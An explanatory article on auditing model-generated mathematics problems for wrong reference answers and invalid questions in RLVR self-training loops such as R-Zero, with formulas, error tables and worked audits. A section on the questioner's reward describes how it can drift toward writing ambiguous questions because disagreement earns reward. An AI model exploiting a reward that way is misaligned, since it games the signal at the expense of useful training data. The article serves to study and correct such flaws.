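# Auditing model-generated mathematics problems for wrong answers and unsolvable questions

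## Generated mathematics problems and the loops that train on them

A synthetic problem is a mathematics question written by a language model, with or without an answer attached. AI developers use large numbers of these problems to train other models, and some train a model on problems that the same model, or a copy of it, produced. In much of this training, a program compares the model's final answer with a stored reference answer, and the model is trained to give matching answers more often. This method depends on the reference answer being right and the question having an answer. Wrong reference answers and unsolvable questions are common enough that researchers audit synthetic problems, checking a random sample to estimate how many in the whole pool are flawed.

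### Rewards within a group of answers

The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it does not, regardless of its reasoning. A widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

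Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and two attempts match the reference answer. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(2 × 6)/8, or about 0.433. Each matching attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ 1.73, and each of the other six gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If all eight attempts match, or none does, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that the standard deviation also sets the strength of the update. With k matches among G attempts, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which peaks when half the attempts match. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) introduced Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the same attempts get advantages of 0.75 and −0.25, but the advantages are still zero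 when all attempts match or none does.

### Why laboratories generate problems

Unanimous groups are common, and they become more common as models improve. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) pooled about 78,000 open-source mathematics problems and sampled eight answers to each from gpt-oss-120b, an open model with roughly 120 billion parameters. Only 12.2% of the problems produced a mix of right and wrong answers. The model failed every time on 6.3% and succeeded every time on the rest. A smaller model can exhaust its data too. In *Golden Goose*, Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026) found that after long training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, only about a quarter of its 136,000 training examples still gave mixed results.

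Developers could collect more human-written problems, but those are expensive, and RLVR can use only the ones whose answers a program can check. Both papers treat the supply as a bottleneck. A generator can produce new problems at low cost, and developers can aim it at the narrow range of difficulty where a particular model succeeds only some of the time.

### Three ways to produce a problem

One family of methods rewrites human-written problems, known as seeds. According to the overview in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), MetaMath rephrases seed problems from different perspectives, while MathScale and KPMath extract topics and key points from existing problems and build new ones around them.

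A second family has a strong model, the teacher, write both the question and the solution. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, gave GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro a randomly chosen human-written problem with its solution, asked for a similar new problem that had a feasible solution, and then asked for a worked answer. They assumed the answers were accurate. Their filter removed duplicates, badly formatted answers and outright model failures, so a well-formatted wrong answer would have passed. Toshniwal, Du and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMathInstruct-2*, used a similar approach to synthesize 592,000 questions for a dataset of 14 million question-solution pairs. Sometimes the teacher writes only the answers. The training data for NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) include 3.7 million responses that DeepSeek models wrote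 to mathematics problems from existing collections.

In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu and colleagues found that a teacher model's variants of hard problems were often shallow, and that training on them gave no clear gain over training on the seed problems themselves. They instead had the teacher break each hard problem into a tree of easier subproblems, write harder versions of the smallest ones, and combine these step by step into a new full-sized problem. Training on these problems raised gpt-oss-120b's average score on eight mathematics benchmarks from 61.2 to 69.8. Generated problems are therefore useful for large models too, although this pipeline relies on teachers and does not train a model on its own output.

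The third family, self-training loops, has no teacher. A model trains in repeated rounds on problems or answers that it or a copy of it produced. In many loops, a questioner writes problems and a solver learns by answering them. The source of the reference answers matters most to an auditor, and it differs a good deal between designs.

- In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) have a single model propose short programs and inputs. Python runs each program, and the output supplies the reference answer. The questions are consequently about code, although the trained models also improved at mathematics.
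- The proposer in *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) drafts a problem together with a Python reference program.
- *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) describes a loop that writes simpler relatives of unsolved problems and checks each solution with the compiler of Lean, a language for formal proofs.
- SPICE, according to the survey of such loops in *Learning What to Practice* (2026), takes both questions and reference answers from documents.
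- R-Zero and Agent0 use the solver's own most frequent answer.

A reference answer that comes from a model in this last way is a pseudo-label. Because the method requires no documents, programs or formal language, it is easy to apply to ordinary mathematics questions, but nothing outside the model has confirmed the answer.

### One round of R-Zero

Most later audits examine the loop introduced in *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). *R-Zero* uses two copies of one base model, a questioner (called the Challenger in the paper) and a solver. Huang, Yu and colleagues ran the loop on open models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and most published evidence on self-training loops comes from models of that size.

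The round begins with the questioner's training. A fixed prompt asks the questioner for a new competition-style problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. The solver, frozen for the moment, answers each problem ten times. Let p be the share of those ten answers that match the most frequent one; this is the solver's answer consistency. The questioner's reward is then

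1 − 2|p − 1/2|

which equals 1 when half the answers agree, 0.4 when eight of ten agree, and 0 when all of them do. A penalty for repetition reduces the reward of questions whose wording resembles others in the same batch, and output in the wrong format earns nothing. The questioner takes five training steps on these rewards.

Huang and colleagues justify the formula with a result from learning theory that a solver can gain the most from problems it solves about half the time. An evenly split group is the most instructive one in GRPO for the same reason. But the theory concerns how often the solver is correct, while p measures only how much its answers agree with each other. Ten answers may differ because a question is hard or because it makes no sense, and the reward is the same in both cases.

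To build the training set, the updated questioner then writes 8,000 candidate questions, and the solver again answers each one ten times. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label. A consistency filter keeps the question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match that label. The label can therefore be an answer that the solver gave only three times out of ten, although the procedure is usually described as a majority vote. Huang and colleagues expected the filter to improve quality as well as difficulty, reasoning that very low agreement often points to an ambiguous question or an unreliable label, but later audits cast doubt on this.

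Finally, the solver trains on the remaining questions for 15 steps. It generates five new answers to each question and receives a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the pseudo-label, with GRPO advantages computed as described above. The next round uses the new solver to evaluate the questioner.

Three rounds of R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, by 6.49 points on seven mathematics benchmarks, even as the accuracy of its pseudo-labels fell. Settings vary between papers that use the name R-Zero. *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 candidate questions per round and kept those on which three to eight of the ten answers agreed. The solver's reward was 0.9 for a matching answer and 0.1 for correct formatting. The two papers' figures therefore come from closely related but different loops.

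### Wrong answers and impossible questions

A label error is a wrong or incomplete reference answer on a valid question. For example, the question "What is the sum of the positive divisors of 12?" might have the reference answer 16. The correct sum is 28, and 16 leaves out 12 itself.

An invalid question has no single gradable answer, because it is contradictory, unsolvable, ambiguous, incomplete or malformed. An example is "A rectangle with whole-number sides has area 12 and perimeter 15. How long is its diagonal?" No such rectangle exists, because whole-number sides always give an even perimeter. A solver that overlooks the words "whole-number" can still calculate a diagonal of √129/2, or about 5.68, and several of its ten answers may well agree on that value. The question would then enter the training set with a plausible-looking pseudo-label.

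Both flaws distort the advantages. In the group of eight above, if the two matching attempts gave 16, each gets +1.73, while an attempt that correctly gave 28 gets −0.58. On the rectangle question, attempts that ignore the contradiction get a positive advantage, and an attempt that points it out gets a negative one. Fixing a label error only requires supplying the correct answer, but someone has to rewrite or discard an invalid question. An audit that reports only the number of bad items therefore gives little guidance on which remedy a pool needs.

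### The flawed-item rate

A flawed item is a problem with either defect. Let v be the validity rate, meaning the share of questions in a pool that are valid, and let e be the share of those valid questions that have a label error. The share of flawed items is

(1 − v) + v·e

The first term counts the invalid questions. The second counts the label errors and includes the factor v because e applies only to valid questions.

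Both terms are necessary, as results from a loop called R-Quest illustrate. Li and colleagues built the loop, in which the solver learns to reject invalid questions, and ran it on Qwen3-4B-Base. In place of human auditors they used GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, which judged 94.5% to 97.5% of the sampled questions valid in rounds four to ten. On the valid questions of round ten, the solver's most frequent answer was correct 54.69% of the time. With v = 0.95 and e = 1 − 0.547 = 0.453, the flawed-item rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.453, or about 0.48. In a pool of 1,000 questions, 50 would be invalid and about 430 more would have a wrong answer, although the validity rate alone would suggest that the pool was nearly clean. The true error rate may be somewhat lower, since Li and colleagues gave no credit for missing answers or cases the judge could not resolve.

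Published percentages often have different denominators, which papers do not always make obvious. Li and colleagues measured validity on questions sampled before the consistency filter, and label accuracy only on the valid questions for which GPT-5.6-Sol could verify an answer. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions per round, asked GPT-4o to answer all of them, and treated its answers as correct, without separating out invalid questions. If GPT-4o had also answered 5.68 to the rectangle question, the pseudo-label would have counted as correct. One minus the accuracy Huang and colleagues report is therefore neither e nor the flawed-item rate, and putting it into the formula would give a meaningless result.

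Measured label accuracy also depends on the judge and the sample. For the first round on the 4-billion-parameter model, Huang and colleagues report an accuracy of 79.0% with GPT-4o as the judge and 71.0% in a separate analysis with Gemini, neither based on human checking.

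## How a generated problem gets a wrong answer or has none

A language model can write a well-worded mathematics question without working out whether it has an answer. In R-Zero, the questioner is prompted to think through a new problem and supply a final answer, but the training loop takes its pseudo-label from the solver's votes. No step checks that the conditions in the question can all hold at once. Flaws can therefore enter through the question, the answer, or the rules for selecting training questions.

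### Questions that have no answer

Adding a condition to a working problem is a common way to make it harder, and it can also break the problem. One example in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, which describes a loop called VHG, starts from an existing problem about a triangle with sides a, b and c opposite the angles A, B and C. The problem states that

tan((B − C)/2) · tan(A/2) = 1/29 and tan((C − A)/2) · tan(B/2) = 1/27

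and asks for tan((A − B)/2) · tan(C/2). By the law of tangents, the three products equal (b − c)/(b + c), (c − a)/(c + a) and (a − b)/(a + b). The first condition then gives b : c = 15 : 14 and the second gives c : a = 14 : 13. It follows that a : b = 13 : 15, and the answer is −2/28, or −1/14.

The model's harder version adds the condition a/13 = b/15, which is consistent with the other two conditions, so the new problem is still valid. If the model had written b/16 instead, no triangle would satisfy all three conditions. A solver that used the original conditions would still get −1/14, while one that used the new condition would get −3/29, and neither would necessarily detect the conflict.

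Li and colleagues sorted the invalid questions that R-Zero produces by error type. They ran the loop on Qwen3-4B-Base, took 460 questions from the solver's training set in each of the first five rounds, and had GPT-5.6-Sol try to solve and classify each one. It classified 1,317 as invalid and labeled each of these with the single closest error type.

| Error type | Questions | Share | Invented example |
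|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 380 | 28.9% | Real numbers x and y satisfy x + y = 4 and xy = 5. Find x² + y². |
| No solution | 362 | 27.5% | Find the smallest positive integer whose square leaves remainder 3 on division by 4. |
| Ambiguity | 315 | 23.9% | Ana and Ben each roll a die. What is the probability that one of them rolls a six? |
| Missing information | 181 | 13.7% | A triangle has sides of length 7 and 10. What is its area? |
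| Poorly formed | 72 | 5.5% | Find the remainder of the triangle modulo 7. |
| Other | 7 | 0.5% | |

A solver can give a plausible answer to most of these examples. In the first, the identity x² + y² = (x + y)² − 2xy gives 6, although the squares of two real numbers that sum to 4 always add up to at least 8. The area is 35 if the solver assumes a right angle between the two sides. The probability is 10/36 if "one of them" means exactly one, and 11/36 if it means at least one. The second example is an exception because a square always leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4, and no natural assumption makes the question answerable. The solver's answers to it may vary between attempts.

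A contradiction is hard to distinguish from a question with no solution, and the rubric that Li and colleagues used puts both in one category, which accounts for 56% of the invalid questions. Ambiguity and missing information account for another 38%, and an editor can often fix those by adding a few words.

These shares describe questions that had passed R-Zero's consistency filter, so the mix among all the questions the questioner wrote may differ. They also depend on one judge model and one 4-billion-parameter solver. Other datasets of flawed questions are of little use for estimating how often each kind of error occurs naturally. In *MathDebugger*, Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 erroneous synthetic questions by prompting models to make particular kinds of error, then balanced the set at 500 questions per kind.

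### Wrong answers to valid questions

The simplest source of label errors is a model that answers its own question incorrectly. Another of VHG's generated problems is "How many positive divisors of 10! are perfect squares?" Since 10! = 2⁸ · 3⁴ · 5² · 7, the exponent of 2 in a square divisor can be 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8, the exponent of 3 can be 0, 2 or 4, the exponent of 5 can be 0 or 2, and the exponent of 7 must be 0. That makes 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 divisors. A model that forgot the zero exponents would calculate 4 × 2 × 1 = 8, and 8 would become the reference answer.

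Some early pipelines had no safeguard against wrong answers from the teacher model. Setlur and colleagues, for example, assumed in 2024 that their teacher models' answers were accurate. The human-checked data in *MathDebugger* suggest that this assumption was risky with the models of the time. Liang and colleagues had three models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, answer 2,000 valid synthetic questions, and trained annotators with STEM degrees found 610 of the answers (30.5%) wrong. The error rate was 20% on questions derived from grade-school problems and 37% on those derived from competition problems. Faulty logic accounted for 52% of the errors, faulty calculation for 38%, and faulty expression for the rest. The overall rate is not an estimate for any real pipeline, because current teacher models are much stronger and Liang and colleagues selected which items to keep. The higher error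 rate on harder problems matters more, because developers generate problems to get harder ones.

Small models make far more mistakes when they write the question and answer together. VHG's questioner, also built on Qwen3-4B-Base, writes an integral and its solution, and a program differentiates the solution to check that the result matches the integrand. When the questioner's reinforcement learning began, only 30.6% of its pairs passed.

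#### Several right answers, one of them stored

Some questions have more than one right answer, and the reference answer may contain only one of them. "Find all real x with x² = 5x" has the solutions 0 and 5. A model that divides both sides by x finds only 5. If 5 becomes the reference, every attempt that gives both solutions earns a reward of 0.

When a problem has several correct answers but only one is stored, the wording determines whether this is a label error or an invalid question. The rubric in Li and colleagues' audit accepts a question with several solutions if it explicitly asks for the complete set. "Find an integer n for which n² + n + 41 is not prime" fails that test because it asks for only one integer, while 40, 41 and infinitely many others are correct. If the stored answer were 40, a solver that answered 41 would be marked wrong.

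A better check can sometimes make a question with more than one correct answer usable. For example, sin² x and −cos² x are both antiderivatives of 2 sin x cos x, since they differ by a constant. A comparison with only one of these formulas would reject the other, but VHG's differentiation check accepts both.

#### Answers that the matching program misses

A reference answer can be right and complete and still lead to wrong rewards. The program that compares answers, which *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes as "not a mathematical oracle", extracts text from the response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference. Each step can fail even when the response is correct.

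*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that programs based on hand-written equivalence rules miss alternative forms of an expression such as 0.5π and struggle with units. For example, such a program may reject "180 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours". *TinyV* (2025) documents a case in which two widely used checkers, Prime Verifier and Math Verify, both rejected an answer equivalent to the reference. In its analysis, the main cause of such rejections was ordinary words in the response or the reference. Auditors can measure false rejections without judging any mathematics themselves by using the method in *Where the Verifier Fails*, which rewrites a reference answer in a form that must mean the same thing and counts a false rejection whenever the checker rejects it.

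*Checking the Checkers* (2026) gives a formula for the damage. Let ρ⁺ be the chance that a wrong answer earns a reward and ρ⁻ the chance that a right answer doesn't. The difference in expected reward between right and wrong answers is then

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

and this factor scales the training signal. A checker that misses 10% of right answers and never accepts a wrong one has J = 0.9. Training is somewhat weaker but still favours right answers, at least on average. A wrong reference answer has a much worse effect, because right answers then never match. With ρ⁻ = 1, J can't be positive, and it is negative whenever some wrong answers match the label.

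### Why more votes can make a label worse

Loops without a teacher usually rely on majority voting to avoid such errors. Voting works well when a solver's wrong answers differ from one another, since the right answer can then win even if the solver finds it less than half the time. It fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

Suppose a solver gives the right answer with probability 0.35 and one tempting wrong answer with probability 0.45. The remaining 20% of its responses are spread across so many different answers that none of those answers can win a vote. With ties broken at random, the label is roughly as follows.

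| Votes | Right answer becomes the label | Tempting wrong answer becomes the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 45% |
| 10 | 36% | 64% |
| 64 | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | 13% | 87% |
| 400 | 1% | 99% |

Voting over ten sampled answers is barely better than using one, and each increase beyond ten makes the wrong label more certain, because more samples identify the solver's most likely answer more reliably and that answer is wrong.

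Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. One is sampling variation, in which a small group of votes happens to miss the answer that the model gives most often. The other is population-majority bias, in which the answer the model gives most often is itself wrong. Let ρ be the chance that a single response is right, and let m be the number of votes. If ρ is at most 1/2 − γ for some positive γ, the probability of a wrong label is at least

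1 − e^(−2mγ²)

If each vote is right with probability ρ = 0.4, the majority of 101 votes gives a wrong label with probability at least 87%. If ρ is at least 1/2 + γ, the probability of a wrong label from m votes is at most e^(−2mγ²), so more votes help in this case. The proof assumes only two possible answers and an odd number of votes. With more possible answers, the threshold is no longer one half, and the outcome depends on whether the right answer is the most probable one.

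High agreement doesn't show which case applies, because a solver that makes the same mistake 95% of the time also produces a very stable label. Wang and colleagues conclude that a loop generally can't detect this kind of bias without outside information, and they designed their method to reduce only the effects of sampling variation.

Training on the wrong label then strengthens the mistake. For the solver above, in the notation of *Checking the Checkers*, ρ⁻ is 1 and ρ⁺ is 0.45/0.65, or about 0.69, which gives J = −0.69. Because J is negative, training pushes the solver away from the right answer, and the wrong answer is likely to win by a larger margin in the next round.

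Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, call this process "false-popular mode collapse". They tested models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rose sharply from easier benchmarks to harder ones. The questions came from existing benchmarks, so invalid generated questions cannot explain the rise. A questioner that learns to write harder problems can therefore be expected to lower the accuracy of the solver's labels, even if every problem is valid.

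Voting cannot produce a correct label when all the sampled answers are wrong. Between 4.6% and 8.7% of the integrals in VHG's candidate pools, depending on the round, were valid problems that the solver got wrong in all ten attempts. VHG could keep these problems because its reference answers came from the questioner and had passed the differentiation check.

Using closely related models as questioner and solver may add to the bias. Huang and colleagues, using Gemini as the judge, found that first-round pseudo-labels were 63.4% accurate when a single model played both roles, compared with 71.0% when two separately trained copies did. They suggest that a model is overconfident about problems it wrote. Separate copies still start from the same weights and probably share many misconceptions.

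### What the questioner's reward encourages

The flaws described so far are accidental, but the questioner's reward can make them more common. R-Zero rewards a question when the solver's answers to it disagree, which can happen because the question is flawed, not only because it is hard.

If the solver takes "one of them" in the dice question to mean "exactly one" in five responses and "at least one" in the other five, the answer consistency is 0.5 and the questioner receives the maximum reward of 1. For a clear question that the solver answers the same way every time, the questioner receives 0. The solver made no mathematical mistake in either case, but GRPO makes the questioner more likely to write ambiguous questions like the dice one.

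The incentive may also grow over time. As the solver improves, it answers more of the clear questions consistently, so the questioner has to find harder ones to keep earning rewards. Even a perfect solver can keep giving two different answers to an ambiguous question, because both are defensible.

Among invalid questions, the reward is highest for those with two or three plausible readings, or with a gap that the solver fills in different ways. Other invalid questions get little or no reward. All ten responses to the contradictory question about x and y may well be 6, which gives a reward of zero. If the ten responses are all different, the most frequent answer has a share of only 0.1 and the reward is 0.2.

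*Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (VHG) criticizes a cruder design used in other loops, which reward the questioner when the solver fails. An impossible problem then looks like the hardest one. R-Zero's formula avoids that extreme by giving the highest reward when the solver's answers partly disagree. VHG rewards the questioner only after a separate verifier has accepted the problem.

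A poor matching program can create false disagreement too. If the solver answers an easy question with "1/2" five times and "0.5" five times, and the program treats these as different, the consistency is 0.5 instead of 1, and the questioner gets full reward for an easy question. One form becomes the pseudo-label, and correct responses in the other form are penalized. If six right answers are split equally between two forms, four identical wrong answers win the vote.

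### What the consistency filter keeps

Huang and colleagues call R-Zero's consistency filter "an implicit quality control mechanism", because it removes the low-agreement questions that they expected to be flawed. As evidence they ran the loop on Qwen3-4B-Base without the filter. The average mathematics score fell from 49.07 to 47.35 and the average on general reasoning benchmarks fell from 31.15 to 26.69. (Their text describes the second drop as more than 6 points, but these figures give 4.46.)

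Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6-Sol to check the validity of questions from the fifth round of their R-Zero run. It judged 39.5% of 200 sampled questions valid before filtering. The filter kept questions with consistency between 0.3 and 0.8, and only 27.64% of those were valid, so filtering lowered the share of valid questions in the training set.

These two percentages determine how strongly the filter favoured invalid questions. Let v be the share of valid questions before the filter and v′ the share after it. If the filter keeps a fraction k₁ of the valid questions and a fraction k₂ of the invalid ones, then

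v′/(1 − v′) = (k₁/k₂) · v/(1 − v)

There were 0.395/0.605 = 0.653 valid questions for each invalid one before the filter, and 0.2764/0.7236 = 0.382 afterwards. The ratio k₁/k₂ is 0.382/0.653, or about 0.585, so a valid question was a little more than half as likely to survive the filter as an invalid one.

This estimate has a wide margin of error, and Li and colleagues don't state how many of the retained questions they checked. If they checked the questions the filter kept from the same sample of 200, the only count that gives 27.64% is 34 valid questions out of 123. In that case the filter kept 34 of 79 valid questions (43%) and 89 of 121 invalid ones (74%), and a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of those two rates runs from about 0.44 to 0.77. Sampling error alone would then be unlikely to explain the difference, although the judge model's errors could still affect it.

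The two papers' findings are compatible because the filter removes questions at both ends of the scale. An invented pool of 1,000 questions, with totals chosen to resemble the fifth round, illustrates this.

| Answer consistency | Questions | Valid | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 150 | 19 | 13% |
| 0.3 to 0.8 | 600 | 166 | 28% |
| Above 0.8 | 250 | 210 | 84% |
| All | 1,000 | 395 | 39.5% |

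Huang and colleagues' argument is correct for the top row. Removing only the low-consistency questions would raise the share of valid questions from 39.5% to 44%. But the filter also removes the high-consistency questions, most of which are valid because clear, easy questions tend to produce agreement. Removing both groups lowers the share to 28%.

Removing those easy questions can still improve the solver's scores. In most groups of attempts at them, all the answers would agree, so without the filter the solver would spend much of its short training on questions it learns nothing from. The ablation shows that the filter helps training, but not that the remaining questions are higher quality, because Huang and colleagues didn't measure validity with and without the filter.

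The two results also come from different rounds, the score of 49.07 from the third and Li and colleagues' comparison from the fifth, when a larger share of the generated questions was invalid. The filter's benefit for difficulty could outweigh its harm to validity in early rounds but not in later ones. A run that removed only the low-consistency questions would help separate the two effects, but neither paper includes one.

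The filter also keeps questions whose labels have weak support, and GRPO gives these labels a disproportionate influence. If a fraction f of the attempts match the label, each matching attempt has an advantage of √((1 − f)/f), which is 0.65 when f = 0.7 and 1.53 when f = 0.3. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that a few attempts at a wrong answer can therefore push the solver toward it, and proposes rewarding a majority answer only when it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead. R-Zero's filter, by contrast, accepts a label with three votes out of ten and discards one with nine.

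## Judging a single problem by hand

An auditor has to work through the mathematics of a generated problem, because a flawed problem can still be carefully worded and get consistent answers from a solver. Reading alone misses flaws even in human-written problems. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge*, cleaned Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. A PhD-level mathematician went through every problem twice to check that it could be solved and graded. Two mathematicians later examined 100 cases in which two judge models disagreed about GPT-5's answers, and traced 14 to a faulty problem. Eleven of these problems had a wrong or incomplete reference answer, which the first check hadn't covered. The other three were ill-posed questions whose ambiguity became clear only when someone tried to solve them.

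### A procedure in six steps

The following steps adapt the instructions that Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol for their audit of R-Zero. A person can follow them equally well.

1. Cover the stored answer and read the question.
2. Restate what the question asks for and what form the answer should take.
3. List the conditions and check each one, first alone and then together with the others.
4. Solve the question, then confirm the result by a second method or by substituting it back.
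5. Classify the question exactly as written, without repairing it.
6. If the question is valid, uncover the stored answer and compare the two answers by meaning.

For the third step, *Code2Math* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a checklist to a model that screens new problems before reading their solutions. The checklist covers zero denominators, logarithms of numbers that aren't positive, probabilities outside the range from 0 to 1, and triangles with one side longer than the other two combined. The model must also write the problem's conditions as a small program and test whether any object satisfies all of them. A human auditor with a computer algebra system can do the same.

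The last step, comparing the answers, can be hard too. One Omni-MATH problem has the reference answer Σ min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1), summed over i from 1 to n, and GPT-5 answered ⌈n(n + 1)/3⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. For n = 4 the sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and 20/3 also rounds up to 7. One judge model rejected GPT-5's answer, but the two expressions are always equal. Two mathematicians needed the help of several models to prove this. Li and colleagues had their reviewing model sort each pair of answers as agreeing, equivalent, conflicting, not comparable or missing. They warn in their instructions that "equal strings are not proof of correctness", since two attempts can share a mistake.

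### Classifying the question

The rubric that Li and colleagues used has six classes. The examples below are invented.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Record as |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Self-contained, solvable and uniquely gradable | Find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5. | Valid |
| B | Meaningful, but open-ended or not precisely gradable | Give an elegant proof that √2 is irrational. | Invalid |
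| C | Missing conditions, several answers or a key ambiguity | A cone has radius 3. Find its volume. | Invalid |
| D | Contradictory or without a solution | Find the prime number between 24 and 28. | Invalid |
| E | Malformed, undefined or unintelligible | Evaluate the vertex as 7 approaches the triangle. | Invalid |
| F | The auditor cannot judge reliably | A question that nobody could settle in the time allowed | Unresolved |

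The last row differs from the original, in which Li and colleagues counted class F as invalid. That is reasonable for building a clean training set, but it inflates an estimate of how many questions are flawed, because an auditor who can't solve a problem has learned very little about whether it is valid.

Most disputes are about the boundary between A and C. A problem that asks for all solutions belongs in A, as long as a grader can check the set objectively. One Omni-MATH problem asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n², and its reference answer lists (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). Ballon and colleagues point out that (9, 2) also works, because 17 divides 85. The question is valid, and the incomplete list is a label error.

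A problem that asks for all solutions may also have none. For example, "Find all real x with x² = −4" could belong in class D because it has no solution, or in class A because "there are none" is a complete and gradable answer. The rubric doesn't settle this case, so the auditors should agree on a rule before they start.

Unstated conventions cause similar trouble. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark covering many subjects, and counted a question as valid only if the conventions it relied on were explicit or standard in the field. "What is √49?" passes this test because the symbol conventionally means the non-negative root. "Find the sum of the first ten natural numbers" fails because mathematicians disagree about whether 0 is a natural number, so the answer could be 45 or 55. A practical rule is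 to solve the question under each common convention and choose class C only if the answers differ.

An unrealistic story doesn't make a question invalid. *Synthesis by Design* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o often rejected generated problems that gave someone too much work or food, although this didn't affect the arithmetic. A problem about a child who eats 90 apples belongs in A, but one about a worker who puts in 30 hours between one midnight and the next belongs in D, because it contradicts a fact needed to interpret the question.

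Class B contains questions that no answer-matching program can grade. Omni-MATH had 115 proof problems, with reference answers such as "Yes, proven", and 54 estimation problems. Many are good exercises, but they are unsuitable for RLVR with a single stored answer.

### Two worked audits

#### A contradictory question

"A school has 200 students. Of these, 140 study French, 120 study German and 40 study both. A student who studies German is chosen at random. What is the probability that the student also studies French?"

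The answer should be a share of the German students, so a number between 0 and 1. Each condition is possible by itself, since neither language has more students than the school and the overlap is smaller than either group. To check the conditions together, the auditor counts the students who study at least one language and gets 140 + 120 − 40 = 220. The school has only 200 students, so the conditions contradict each other. For the other numbers to hold, at least 60 students would have to study both languages.

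An auditor who only solved the question and compared answers would have missed the flaw. Of the 120 students who study German, 40 also study French, so the probability appears to be 1/3, which matches the stored answer. This calculation never uses the figure of 200, and a solver would probably give 1/3 nearly every time.

The question belongs in class D. The auditor records the question as invalid, names the conflicting conditions, and notes that changing 200 to 240 would fix it. The match with the stored answer doesn't affect the classification.

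#### A valid question with a wrong answer

"How many integers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by 6 or by 10, but not by both?"

The answer should be a whole number. The range is clear, the phrase "but not by both" makes the meaning of "or" clear, and the conditions don't conflict. There are 166 multiples of 6 and 100 multiples of 10. A number divisible by both is a multiple of 30, and there are 33 of those. Both counts include these 33 numbers, which the question excludes, so the answer is 166 + 100 − 2 × 33 = 200.

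As a second method, the auditor counts in blocks of 30. Excluding the multiple of 30, each block contains four multiples of 6 and two multiples of 10, which makes six numbers. The 33 complete blocks up to 990 give 198, and 996 and 1,000 bring the total to 200.

The question belongs in class A, so the auditor uncovers the stored answer, which is 234. This conflicts with the auditor's answer of 200, so the auditor looks for the cause before blaming the label. The range contains 16 multiples of 60, the product of 6 and 10, and using that count for the overlap gives the stored answer, 166 + 100 − 2 × 16 = 234. Whoever produced the label had assumed that a number divisible by both 6 and 10 must be a multiple of 60, but 30 is a counterexample. The auditor records a label error and the corrected answer, 200.

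### Blinding

Blinding means hiding information that could influence an auditor's judgment. The stored answer is the most obvious example, because an auditor who knows it is 1/3 has a reason to stop checking after getting 40/120. The auditor also shouldn't see the solver's answer consistency, the training round, another person's label or a model's verdict.

In *Beyond Solving Math Quiz*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that developed R-Zero, used the model DeepSeek R1 to make sound problems incomplete by removing the goal or a premise. R1 explained why each new problem was incomplete and then judged whether it really was. Three PhD students reviewed 128 problems that R1 had judged incomplete. They were not blinded and saw each problem next to the original, along with R1's explanation and verdict. They disagreed with R1 on five of the 128.

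In one of these problems, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel 1 kilometer, and the solver must find the length of a hallway. The original also gives the time the robot needs to cross the hallway, 90 seconds. A reviewer who compares the two versions can see what is missing without trying to solve the problem. This comparison fails when the missing premise was redundant. For example, a problem might give a right triangle with legs of 6 and 8 and a hypotenuse of 10 and ask for the area. It can still be solved without the hypotenuse, but a reviewer who has just read a confident explanation of what is missing may accept the verdict that it is unsolvable.

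High agreement could therefore mean that R1 was accurate or that the reviewers deferred to it. If the students had independently worked through only a quarter of the problems and accepted R1's verdict on the rest, their five disagreements would imply about 20 errors among the 128, or 16% instead of 4%. There is no evidence that they worked this way, but the published result would be the same if they had.

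In a blinded check, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) had three annotators sort 155 model responses by how they handled true and false claims, without seeing the judge model's labels. The comparison with the judge excluded 29 responses to which each annotator gave a different label. On the other 126, the judge matched the majority 119 times, or 94.4%. This is almost identical to the unblinded result but much stronger evidence, because the annotators could not defer to the judge. However, if the judge had been wrong on all 29 excluded responses, its agreement would have been only 119 out of 155, or 77%.

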